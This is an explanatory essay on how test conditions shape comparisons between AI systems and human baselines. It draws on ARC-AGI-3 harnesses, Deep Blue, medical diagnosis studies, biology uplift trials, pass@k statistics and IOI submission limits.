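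ARC Prize says that people and machines received identical information, but they couldn't keep the same amount of it. A person remembers why she made her last move, and the official harness removed that memory from the model. However, even the official harness let a model carry written notes forward word for word, while the human testers had no scratch pad. Neither removing the model's reasoning nor keeping it matches human conditions exactly. Keeping it seems closer, though a model's exact record of its thoughts is better than most people's memory.

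ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on games that aren't public. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

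| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Each row compares the harnesses at the same effort setting, and the difference is large in every row. It is smallest at maximum effort, possibly because a model that thinks longer can reconstruct more of what it has lost. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better there with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize bases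 each score on a single run, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% may be chance.

TNW also corrected its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had earned its score on the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The improvement between models is still very large, but about 37 points of the apparent gap came from changing the conditions.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every model the same interface. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare models with people, though, since conditions that are fair between models aren't necessarily fair between models and people. With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it did better than the typical person who completed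 a level, and ARC Prize hadn't given it a code interpreter.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with an interpreter, in a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no interpreter. The score for people with code is therefore the only one missing from the four in the design above. Most people can't program and would probably gain nothing from an interpreter. A good programmer might gain a lot in the maze game, though half an hour isn't long to discover the rules, write a solver and finish every level.

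## Reference works, web search and memorised knowledge

Candidates may consult reference works during an *open-book* test but not during a *closed-book* test. A person taking a closed-book test has only her memory, but a computer may have the reference works stored inside it.

### Deep Blue's databases

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second, but it could also look some moves up. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* describes an opening book with more than 4,000 positions and 700,000 grandmaster games, as well as a database of endgames.

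A chess program's opening book lists good moves for the start of a game, when there are too many reasonable continuations to calculate them all well. It can spare the program from calculating roughly the first ten moves. Deep Blue also had a summary of what grandmasters had played in several million opening positions. Programmers build an endgame database by working backwards from the possible checkmates with a few pieces on the board, until they have the correct result and the best move for every arrangement of those pieces. A program that reaches one of these positions can play the rest of the game perfectly.

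Kasparov had no such help. Article 11 of the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, forbids players to use notes, sources of information or advice during a game, or to analyse on a second board. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a person playing against a computer should have the same tables as the computer.

Under matched conditions, Kasparov would also have had an opening book and an endgame database, though the opening book would probably have helped him less. Grandmasters study openings extensively, so he already knew much of what an opening book contains. Nobody could memorise a large endgame database, and a player who has one doesn't need to understand the positions it covers. We can't tell from the match how much either contributed to the result, because Deep Blue didn't also play without them.

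Kasparov also complained that he hadn't seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM had prepared for the openings it expected him to choose. None of that special preparation came up in the match, so it can't explain his defeat. But his complaint about the earlier games has some merit, because studying them might have helped him.

Equalising references has a limit. Canaan and colleagues mention the philosophical idea of the extended mind, that it matters little whether a resource is inside or outside the thinker. If Kasparov may use Deep Blue's tables on that ground, he may also use its search program, and then the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides. A shared endgame database already comes close to this in the positions it covers.

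### Two readings of a closed-book score

Deep Blue's engineers could have listed its databases and disconnected them, but a language model has no separate database that holds what it learned in training. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The trained model can state many of the facts and theorems in that text, but it can't consult the text itself.

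Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, gives a good example of how much knowing the right theorem can help. He tested three versions of ChatGPT on mathematics problems, most of which he had written himself. One was a geometry proof that had taken him three hours. All three versions, including one that he ran with web search switched off, found a much simpler proof using a theorem of Cauchy's that Davis hadn't known, about the width and perimeter of convex figures.

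One could say that the model took the exam with a library, since it had much of the mathematics ever published, while Davis had only what he remembered. One could also say that the model had learned Cauchy's theorem before the test, as a better-read mathematician might have done, and nobody considers it cheating when a student remembers what they have read.

A closed-book model works more like a well-read student than like someone with a library. A person with a library can check the exact wording of a theorem, whereas the model can't, and may misremember the theorem or make one up. But the model's training text is on the scale of a library, more than any mathematician could read, let alone one who also had to know medicine and law. That text may even have included the exam itself, with the answers.

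Testing a model on problems published after its training ended can show whether it relies on memorised answers. If it does well on older questions and badly on comparable newer ones, it probably remembered the answers to the older ones. If it does equally well on both, memorised answers can't explain much of its score. But the model may still have had the equivalent of a reference library, because a newly published medical case is usually about a disease described in textbooks, and the model can solve it with knowledge from its training.

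An experimenter can test how much of a model's lead comes from its knowledge by giving people a library too. If the lead disappears, it came mostly from knowledge. A lead that remains is harder to interpret, because people with a library still have to know what to look up and have limited time to read. Another approach is to use problems that reading does little to help solve, such as the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules each player has to discover.

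Two studies of medical diagnosis show how much these conditions can matter. They used similar cases, but the doctors could use references in only one of them.

### Twenty-one doctors without their books

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (June 2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

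The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case file answers each request, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. It gives only the information requested, so the solver has to think of the right question. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The benchmark also adds up what the visits and tests would have cost in the United States.

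Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, is a harness that can run different models. Its best results came with OpenAI's o3.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with cost limits | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without cost limits | 81.9% | $4,735 |
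| MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that the company's system was correct up to 85% of the time, more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians". Fortune (2025) quoted the company's claim that the system's clinical reasoning exceeded that of "any individual physician" in many respects.

The 21 physicians came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were generalists in hospitals, so none was a specialist. Each worked alone through a text chat. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%, which was still less than GPT-4o.

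Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They had good reason, since the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Some search engines also now show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than a chatbot's. But the ban covered far more than the published answers. Doctors normally have treatment guidelines, textbooks and colleagues to consult, as the researchers acknowledge. They could probably have given the physicians an offline reference work that didn't include these cases.

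The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Physicians given that instruction may well give up on a hard case sooner than they would with a real patient.

The doctors' lack of access to specialists may matter more than their lack of reference books. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist to complete the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues say that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or with entire hospital teams. Their experiment compares the machine only with individual generalists, so it only weakly supports a claim about any individual physician. A neurologist, for example, might do much better than these doctors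 on the neurological cases.

The published cases could provide a specialist baseline. They come from teaching conferences at which an expert physician proposes a diagnosis from the patient's history and preliminary test results, so someone could count how often those experts were right. The experts would have had time to prepare, which is very different from the 12 minutes in Microsoft's study but closer to how hospitals handle a baffling patient.

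### The simulated panel

MAI-DxO also had something like colleagues, because it makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diseases, another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the work for errors. The panel has to agree before it asks a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses the final answer.

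This is plainly unequal, since the physicians couldn't even ask one another for advice. But judging by the table, the inequality explains little of the difference in accuracy. The most accurate version beat the physicians by 65.6 points, and o3 alone beat them by 58.7. The panel added 3.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and combining several runs added another 3.6. The panel mainly helped o3 by ordering fewer expensive tests. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

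The figures don't all come from the same cases, because the AI systems attempted all 304 and the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. This difference doesn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56. One configuration of MAI-DxO with o3 got 83.9% of them right.

Those 56 cases also serve as a test for memorised answers. Microsoft kept them from the developers until the system was finished, and the journal published most of them after the models' training data ended. If o3 had been relying on remembered cases, its score should have fallen on these. o3 also did the grading, which is a more natural worry, but physicians at Microsoft rechecked 112 of the diagnoses, half from the machine and half from people, and disagreed with only five of the grades. They thought four of those were too strict.

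So the machine didn't do well just by remembering the answers. But it still had whatever medical knowledge it gained in training, and we can't tell from Microsoft's study how much of the gap the physicians would have closed with their reference works.

### What search was worth to doctors

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), Google's study of its diagnostic model AMIE, measured this directly using 302 cases from the same journal series. Twenty American generalists, all board-certified in internal medicine and with a median of nine years' experience, read the patient's history and wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses. This time they got the history all at once instead of having to ask for it.

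Two doctors read each case, and both wrote their first list without any help. One then revised their list using search engines and other medical resources. The other could also use AMIE. The most popular resource in the search group was UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, followed by Google and PubMed, an index of medical research.

| Condition | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | Correct diagnosis at the top |
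|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE and search | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

The search group gained 8.3 percentage points after searching: 37 of its 302 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 12 lost it, a net gain of 25. The group finished at 44.4%, so it must have started at 36.1%. By the same calculation, the AMIE group started at 31.1% and gained 20.5 points. Subtracting 33.6% from 44.4% would overstate the search group's gain as 10.8 points, because 33.6% is the average for both groups' unassisted lists.

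The 8.3-point gain may overstate the value of search, because the doctors were also taking a second look at the case, and no group took a second look without tools. But some doctors said they tended to stick to their first list, so they might have gained more if they could have searched from the start.

The 12 lists that got worse show that references can mislead. A doctor may list the right diagnosis, then remove it after reading about a disease that seems to fit better.

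AMIE was well ahead of the unassisted doctors and 14.7 points ahead of the doctors with search, even though it could read only text while the doctors also saw images and tables of test results. Its lead didn't come from listing more diagnoses, since it scored 59.4% when the researchers counted only as many of its diagnoses as the doctors had given for the same case.

They also checked for memorised cases. On the minority of cases whose text didn't overlap with AMIE's training data, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first 35.4% of the time, slightly more than on the full set, and included it somewhere in its list 55.4% of the time, slightly less than on the full set. The doctors with search included it 46.2% of the time, so AMIE's lead was 9.2 points on these cases instead of 14.7. With so few cases, the change could easily be due to chance.

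References therefore account for some of the difference between doctors and AMIE, but probably not all of it. The rest could still be a difference in knowledge, because the doctors spent about seven minutes revising each list, which is too little time to read much of the medical literature.

The 8.3 points can't simply be added to the physicians' score in Microsoft's study, because the tasks were different, but they give a rough idea of how much references help. Even if references had doubled the physicians' score, a much larger improvement than Google found in its doctors' full lists, the physicians would have scored about 40% against the machine's 80%. The ban on references made Microsoft's comparison less fair but very probably didn't decide who won. Neither study shows whether including specialists would have changed the result.

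### When a library is little use

Some of Google's doctors said that searching was hard when they didn't know how to start or narrow a query. Reference works are most useful to people who already know enough to look up the right thing, as an older benchmark called GPQA shows.

GPQA has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wanted questions that people couldn't answer simply by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had a doctorate in the field or were working towards one got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Web access therefore did little to make up for the outsiders' lack of the knowledge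 that the experts had already learned.

These scores show that "people with internet access" can be a very low baseline. A machine that scored 50% on GPQA would easily beat them but still be well behind the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on a harder subset of the questions when the benchmark came out, and later models have improved substantially.

That selection, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Because the makers used these people's answers to choose the questions, the same answers can't fairly measure how well people do on them. The expert checkers would automatically score 100%, while a new group of equally good experts would probably score lower.

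A model with web search has less of this difficulty than outsiders do, because it usually knows the vocabulary of every field. Search may still add to what the model has already learned. When Davis tested o4-mini-high, a version of ChatGPT, on his 20 problems, it got 65% with web search off and about 83% with it on.

Open-book conditions probably contributed little to this improvement. Davis saw signs that the model had consulted the web on only one problem, where it listed seven references. None of them helped, and its answer was wrong. The improvement came from four other problems, and he couldn't see why a search would have helped with any of them. Looking something up had obvious value only for a question about a certain kind of prime number, which the model got right without search.

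Davis also considered 20 problems too few for a confident conclusion. Models vary from run to run, so four extra correct answers could be partly luck. The web search setting may also have switched on something else. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the setting did, so Davis could report that he had chosen it but not which resources the model had used. For comparison, he guessed that a capable mathematics student with computational software would score 80% to 90%, though he had tried the problems only on himself.

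### The internet as the control group

Researchers who study whether AI could help people misuse biology or chemistry try to measure *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what someone could already do. Anyone who might misuse a model can already search the web, so these researchers usually give the control group internet access. Otherwise, they would credit the model with everything that an ordinary search could have turned up.

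Some developers build the same comparison into their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework concerned with "material uplift", meaning help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. The developer would measure it with controlled trials of people with and without the model. According to the evaluation, the framework does not define how much uplift would be material.

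Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on practical laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models from mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

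The main measure was whether a participant completed the central sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did, compared with five of the 76 without, and the difference wasn't significant. With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate difference. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model might also have made success slightly less likely. People with models did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

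A comparison without internet access would have missed that participants both with and without language models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For work that depends on skilled hands, watching someone do it could plausibly help more than reading an explanation. Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did.

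Hong and colleagues restricted the control group's internet access to imitate a novice working without outside help. They blocked email and messaging, and participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. Someone with a knowledgeable friend might gain less from a model. The researchers also had to block language models on the laptops and the network, but four people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study.

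Keeping AI out of a control group will probably get harder as it becomes a normal part of searching the web. Evaluators could instead compare each new model with the models people already have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that this can be useful for judging what a particular release adds, but warns against relying on it alone. Suppose each new model is 10% more helpful to a would-be attacker than the one before, and regulators consider a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the help available would be 2.6 times what it was, although no single comparison would have shown an increase of more than 10%.

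## How many attempts in parallel raise a machine's score

In one of Tao's variations on the olympiad, the team leader submits only the best of six students' solutions. A developer can do the same with thousands of copies of a model. How much this raises the score depends mostly on how often a single attempt succeeds and whether there is a way to identify a successful one.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

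Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.95, two both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and ten all fail with probability 0.95^10, which is about 0.60. At least one of the ten therefore succeeds about 40% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

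pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 attempts, the model has a 92% chance of solving this problem at least once. It is no better than before, and would still usually fail if allowed only one attempt.

Using a model's average score on a whole benchmark as p can give badly wrong results. Suppose a model has p = 0.1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Its average for a single attempt is still 5%, but it will never solve any of the problems in the second group, however many times it tries.

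| Attempts per problem | Every problem has p = 0.05 | Half have p = 0.1, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | just under 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Calculating a score for several attempts from the average single-attempt success rate overstates the result unless every problem is equally hard for the model. We therefore can't work out from a single-attempt score alone how much more attempts would add.

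The problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 short Python problems. They print three that Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts would almost certainly solve the easiest, and would solve the middle one 84% of the time and the hardest 5% of the time. A hundred attempts would solve the hardest only 39% of the time.

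The developer can also choose how much the attempts differ through a setting called temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A team leader who planned to hand in the best of six solutions would similarly want the students to try different approaches, even if some were worse on average.

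### Estimating the curve from a pool of runs

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate it. If they make n runs, count the number c that are correct, and put c/n into the formula, the result is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues point out.

For example, suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester estimates it from two runs. A quarter of the time both runs fail, and the formula gives 0%. Half the time exactly one succeeds, and it gives 75%. A quarter of the time both succeed, and it gives 100%. These estimates average 62.5%.

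Chen and colleagues instead consider every group of k runs that one could draw from the pool, and ask what fraction of the groups contains at least one correct run. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures, and the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester averages this over the problems. In the example, the only group of two is the whole pool, so the estimate is 0% when both runs fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%. If two of ten runs are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the pass@5 estimate is 78%. The biased method would give 67%.

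The pool should be much larger than k, because an estimate from few runs is noisy. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100. Even 200 runs can't reliably distinguish a very hard problem from an impossible one. If p is 0.001, most pools of 200 will contain no success, yet 1,000 attempts would solve the problem 63% of the time.

### Picking out the right attempt

A correct attempt counts towards pass@k even if nobody could tell it from the wrong ones. A student who wrote a hundred answers to an exam question and got one right would still have to work out which one to hand in.

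Chen and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts using an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but finding it required running every attempt through the same tests that defined a correct answer. The researchers also tried submitting only the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per word. That solved 44.5% of the problems, a gain of about seven points out of the 40 that a hundred attempts could add.

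The tests in this experiment are a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an attempt is correct or measures how good it is. A verifier works best when checking is much easier than solving. For example, a proof assistant can check in minutes a formal proof that took months to find.

Making more attempts doesn't fix a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' problems had an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program could pass all of them and still fail on some other input. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the tests, and another 5% are wrong and also pass. After a hundred attempts, at least one program will almost certainly have passed, but the first one to pass will be wrong half the time.

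A *majority vote* needs no verifier. The system makes many attempts and gives the most common final answer. This works for an exam like the AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but not for one that asks for proofs, since two correct proofs rarely match word for word. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a simple vote beat more elaborate sequential methods when there was no verifier.

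A vote can succeed even if most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote among a hundred attempts will nearly always be right. But if 40% reach the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win. As attempts are added, it becomes more likely to win, so the voting score on that problem approaches zero while pass@k approaches 100%.

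When proofs are written in ordinary language, either the model or a person has to choose the best attempt. MathArena, which independently tests models on contest problems, had the models choose for the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and human graders then marked the winner. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which Grok's developer xAI commissioned, MathArena had found that this method nearly doubled performance on earlier data. Grok 4 still scored only 12%, or 21% with a different prompt, and none of its graded solutions earned more than three of the seven points.

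Many of Grok's attempts gave a final answer with no argument, so there may have been no complete proof among them. But the graders saw only the winners, and a good proof might have lost to a worse one. In a tournament with 32 entries, the winner must win five rounds. If the judge picks the better of two proofs 80% of the time, a single correct proof among 31 wrong ones wins only about a third of the time.

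OpenAI's system was much better at choosing among its solutions in the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that several models generated solutions and the system itself selected which to submit. Its first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The best human team solved 11. The system may have chosen better partly because a model can run a program on examples before submitting it, but these models were also far stronger than Codex.

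### Tasks with a graded score

Some tasks have no right answer, only better and worse results, such as how fast a program runs. *Best-of-n* then means making n attempts and submitting the one judged best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is roughly

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

The square root comes from the shape of the distribution. The share of attempts that score more than z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). The best of n attempts should score near the level that only one attempt in n exceeds, and setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n).

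Wang and colleagues use this formula to explain their results, but they also calculate the exact values, which are lower. The formula puts the best of ten attempts 2.15 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is 1.54, and the best of a hundred at 3.03 instead of 2.51. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. By the exact values, the first ten attempts add about 1.5 standard deviations, and the next ninety add less than one more.

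The exact version can be very accurate. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, training a program to classify the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. From those figures, the exact version predicts 81.7 for the best of a hundred agents, and the measured score was 81.5. The square-root formula predicts 87.9. It also goes wrong when scores cluster near the maximum, or when many runs fail outright, because failures increase the standard deviation without improving the best runs.

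The expected best score from n runs can be estimated from a larger pool by averaging the highest score over every possible group of n runs. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k in much the same way. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

### A hundred agents, alone or in teams

A developer with enough computing power for a hundred agents could run them separately and keep the best result, or let them work together. Wang and colleagues compared these options, and a compromise between them, on 12 long tasks that ranged from groundwater modelling to exploiting a known security flaw in a browser. Most agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours (six on the browser task). For each task, the researchers made about 100 separate runs and formed about ten teams of ten. Team members could post notes on a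 shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was its members' best result.

These are five of the tasks. Higher is better in every row, but the units differ.

| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
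| Speeding up part of a language model | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Generating text quickly on one chip | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Adding more separate agents helped less as their number grew, since 50 achieved at least 81% of the gain from 100. Sharing within teams helped most on tasks where a lone agent made little progress, such as the formal proof. It didn't help with generating text, where almost every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

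One team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks tested, by 8% to 30%. On two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. A large team may settle on a good idea too soon because agents copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers ran only one or two teams of 100 on each task, and the forum's index showed those teams only the newest posts and the ones they hadn't read.

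Teams scored worse with a manager. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while a single team without a manager averaged 76.5.

The advantage of teams also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams stayed clearly ahead at the largest budget on two tasks, and on one of those a single team scored far above every other run. On the other six, teams were slightly ahead, level or slightly behind. The 27% therefore applies to one small model and is not a general estimate of the benefit of teams.

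On the node-classification task, the researchers also compared running one agent for 12 hours with running two for six. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so the extra time added almost nothing. A team of two averaged 57.4 after six hours. The paper's main text presents this as a success for teams, but in its appendix the better of two agents working separately averaged 57.6, so the gain came from making a second attempt. The researchers took the six-hour scores from the midpoint of 12-hour runs, and an agent with a six-hour limit might have paced itself differently.

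### What a team of coding agents costs

In these experiments, agents usually got feedback from the scorer while they worked. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied a task where the final tests stay hidden. An agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write another that behaves the same way. In a team, a lead agent divides the work and combines the results. These figures are averages over 200 programs with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, for teams whose lead waits while the others work. "Reward" runs from 0 to 1.

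| Arrangement | Reward | Cost per task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief instructions | 0.52 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Team, brief instructions | 0.62 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| One agent, detailed instructions | 0.58 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, detailed instructions | 0.63 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Team used only for planning | 0.63 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
| Planning team running a cheaper model | 0.60 | $0.40 | 3.7 |

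With brief instructions, a team raised the reward by 0.10 but cost more than five times as much as one agent and took longer. Giving one agent better instructions achieved over half of that gain for 14 cents. The extra agents were most useful for investigating the original program before anyone wrote code. On another benchmark, which supplied an outline of the program, Samway and colleagues found that extra agents were instead most useful for writing it. Teams of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost about twice as much as one Haiku agent and did no better.

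The $1.28 team is compared here with a single solo attempt, but it costs as much as five. Five separate attempts might do as well as the team, but someone would have to choose between them without seeing the hidden tests.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

A contest can limit how much a machine gains from many attempts by capping submissions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, lets each contestant submit up to 50 programs per problem. Judging software scores every submission, and contestants keep their best score on each part of a problem. The students therefore also have a verifier, but they can use it only 50 times per problem.

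OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and described the result in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The system had the same ten hours as the students to solve six problems, and it generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, an average of more than one program a second. Elsewhere the paper gives this figure for each part of a problem, which would make the rate higher.

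To choose 50 of these programs to submit, the system wrote its own test inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs, to avoid submitting near-duplicates. It then ranked the groups using the contest's public examples, its own tests and a scoring function that OpenAI had trained for this. Afterwards, OpenAI calculated what the system would have scored under other rules. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

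| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection strategy | 362.14 |
| o3, tested later | 50 | The attempts that used the most computing | 395.64 |

With 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362 points, which would have won gold by about two points. The extra 149 points came from allowing it 200 times as many submissions to the official judge.

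The right score to compare with the students' is 213, because they also had 50 submissions. The higher score is still useful because it shows roughly what the model could do for a programmer who already had a complete set of tests and could discard every solution that failed them. Without such tests, a programmer would get results closer to the 213.

This was a 2024 model, and the submission limit no longer keeps the best systems from reaching a gold-medal score. OpenAI's o3 passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions chosen from about 1,000 attempts per problem, in a test OpenAI ran after the contest. In 2025 a new OpenAI system kept to the 50-submission limit and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

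Models that anyone can download reached the same standard, but with a great many attempts. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached a gold-level score on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, again by generating many programs, grouping them and ranking the groups. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the same problems with up to 2,000 generated programs, just above the gold threshold of 438.3, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The model saw the judge's verdicts on earlier attempts, so its attempts weren't independent and the pass@k formula doesn't apply.

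Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a small NVIDIA model scored 291 on the 2025 problems, well short of gold. The same model scored 468 with a procedure that repeatedly generated, tested and revised solutions.

A larger NVIDIA system then attempted the 2026 problems during the contest. Ginsburg reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The machine's score comes from its developer, but if the system kept to the students' submission limit, a looser limit can't explain its 37-point lead.

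Many attempts may still have contributed to a machine's score, because the IOI limits how many programs a contestant can submit but not how many they can write and discard. A student has time to write only a few programs for each problem, so the limit of 50 restricts her much less than it restricts a system with thousands to choose from. The limit favours the student in that respect, but the rules don't give her the thousands of extra attempts that the system can make and discard.

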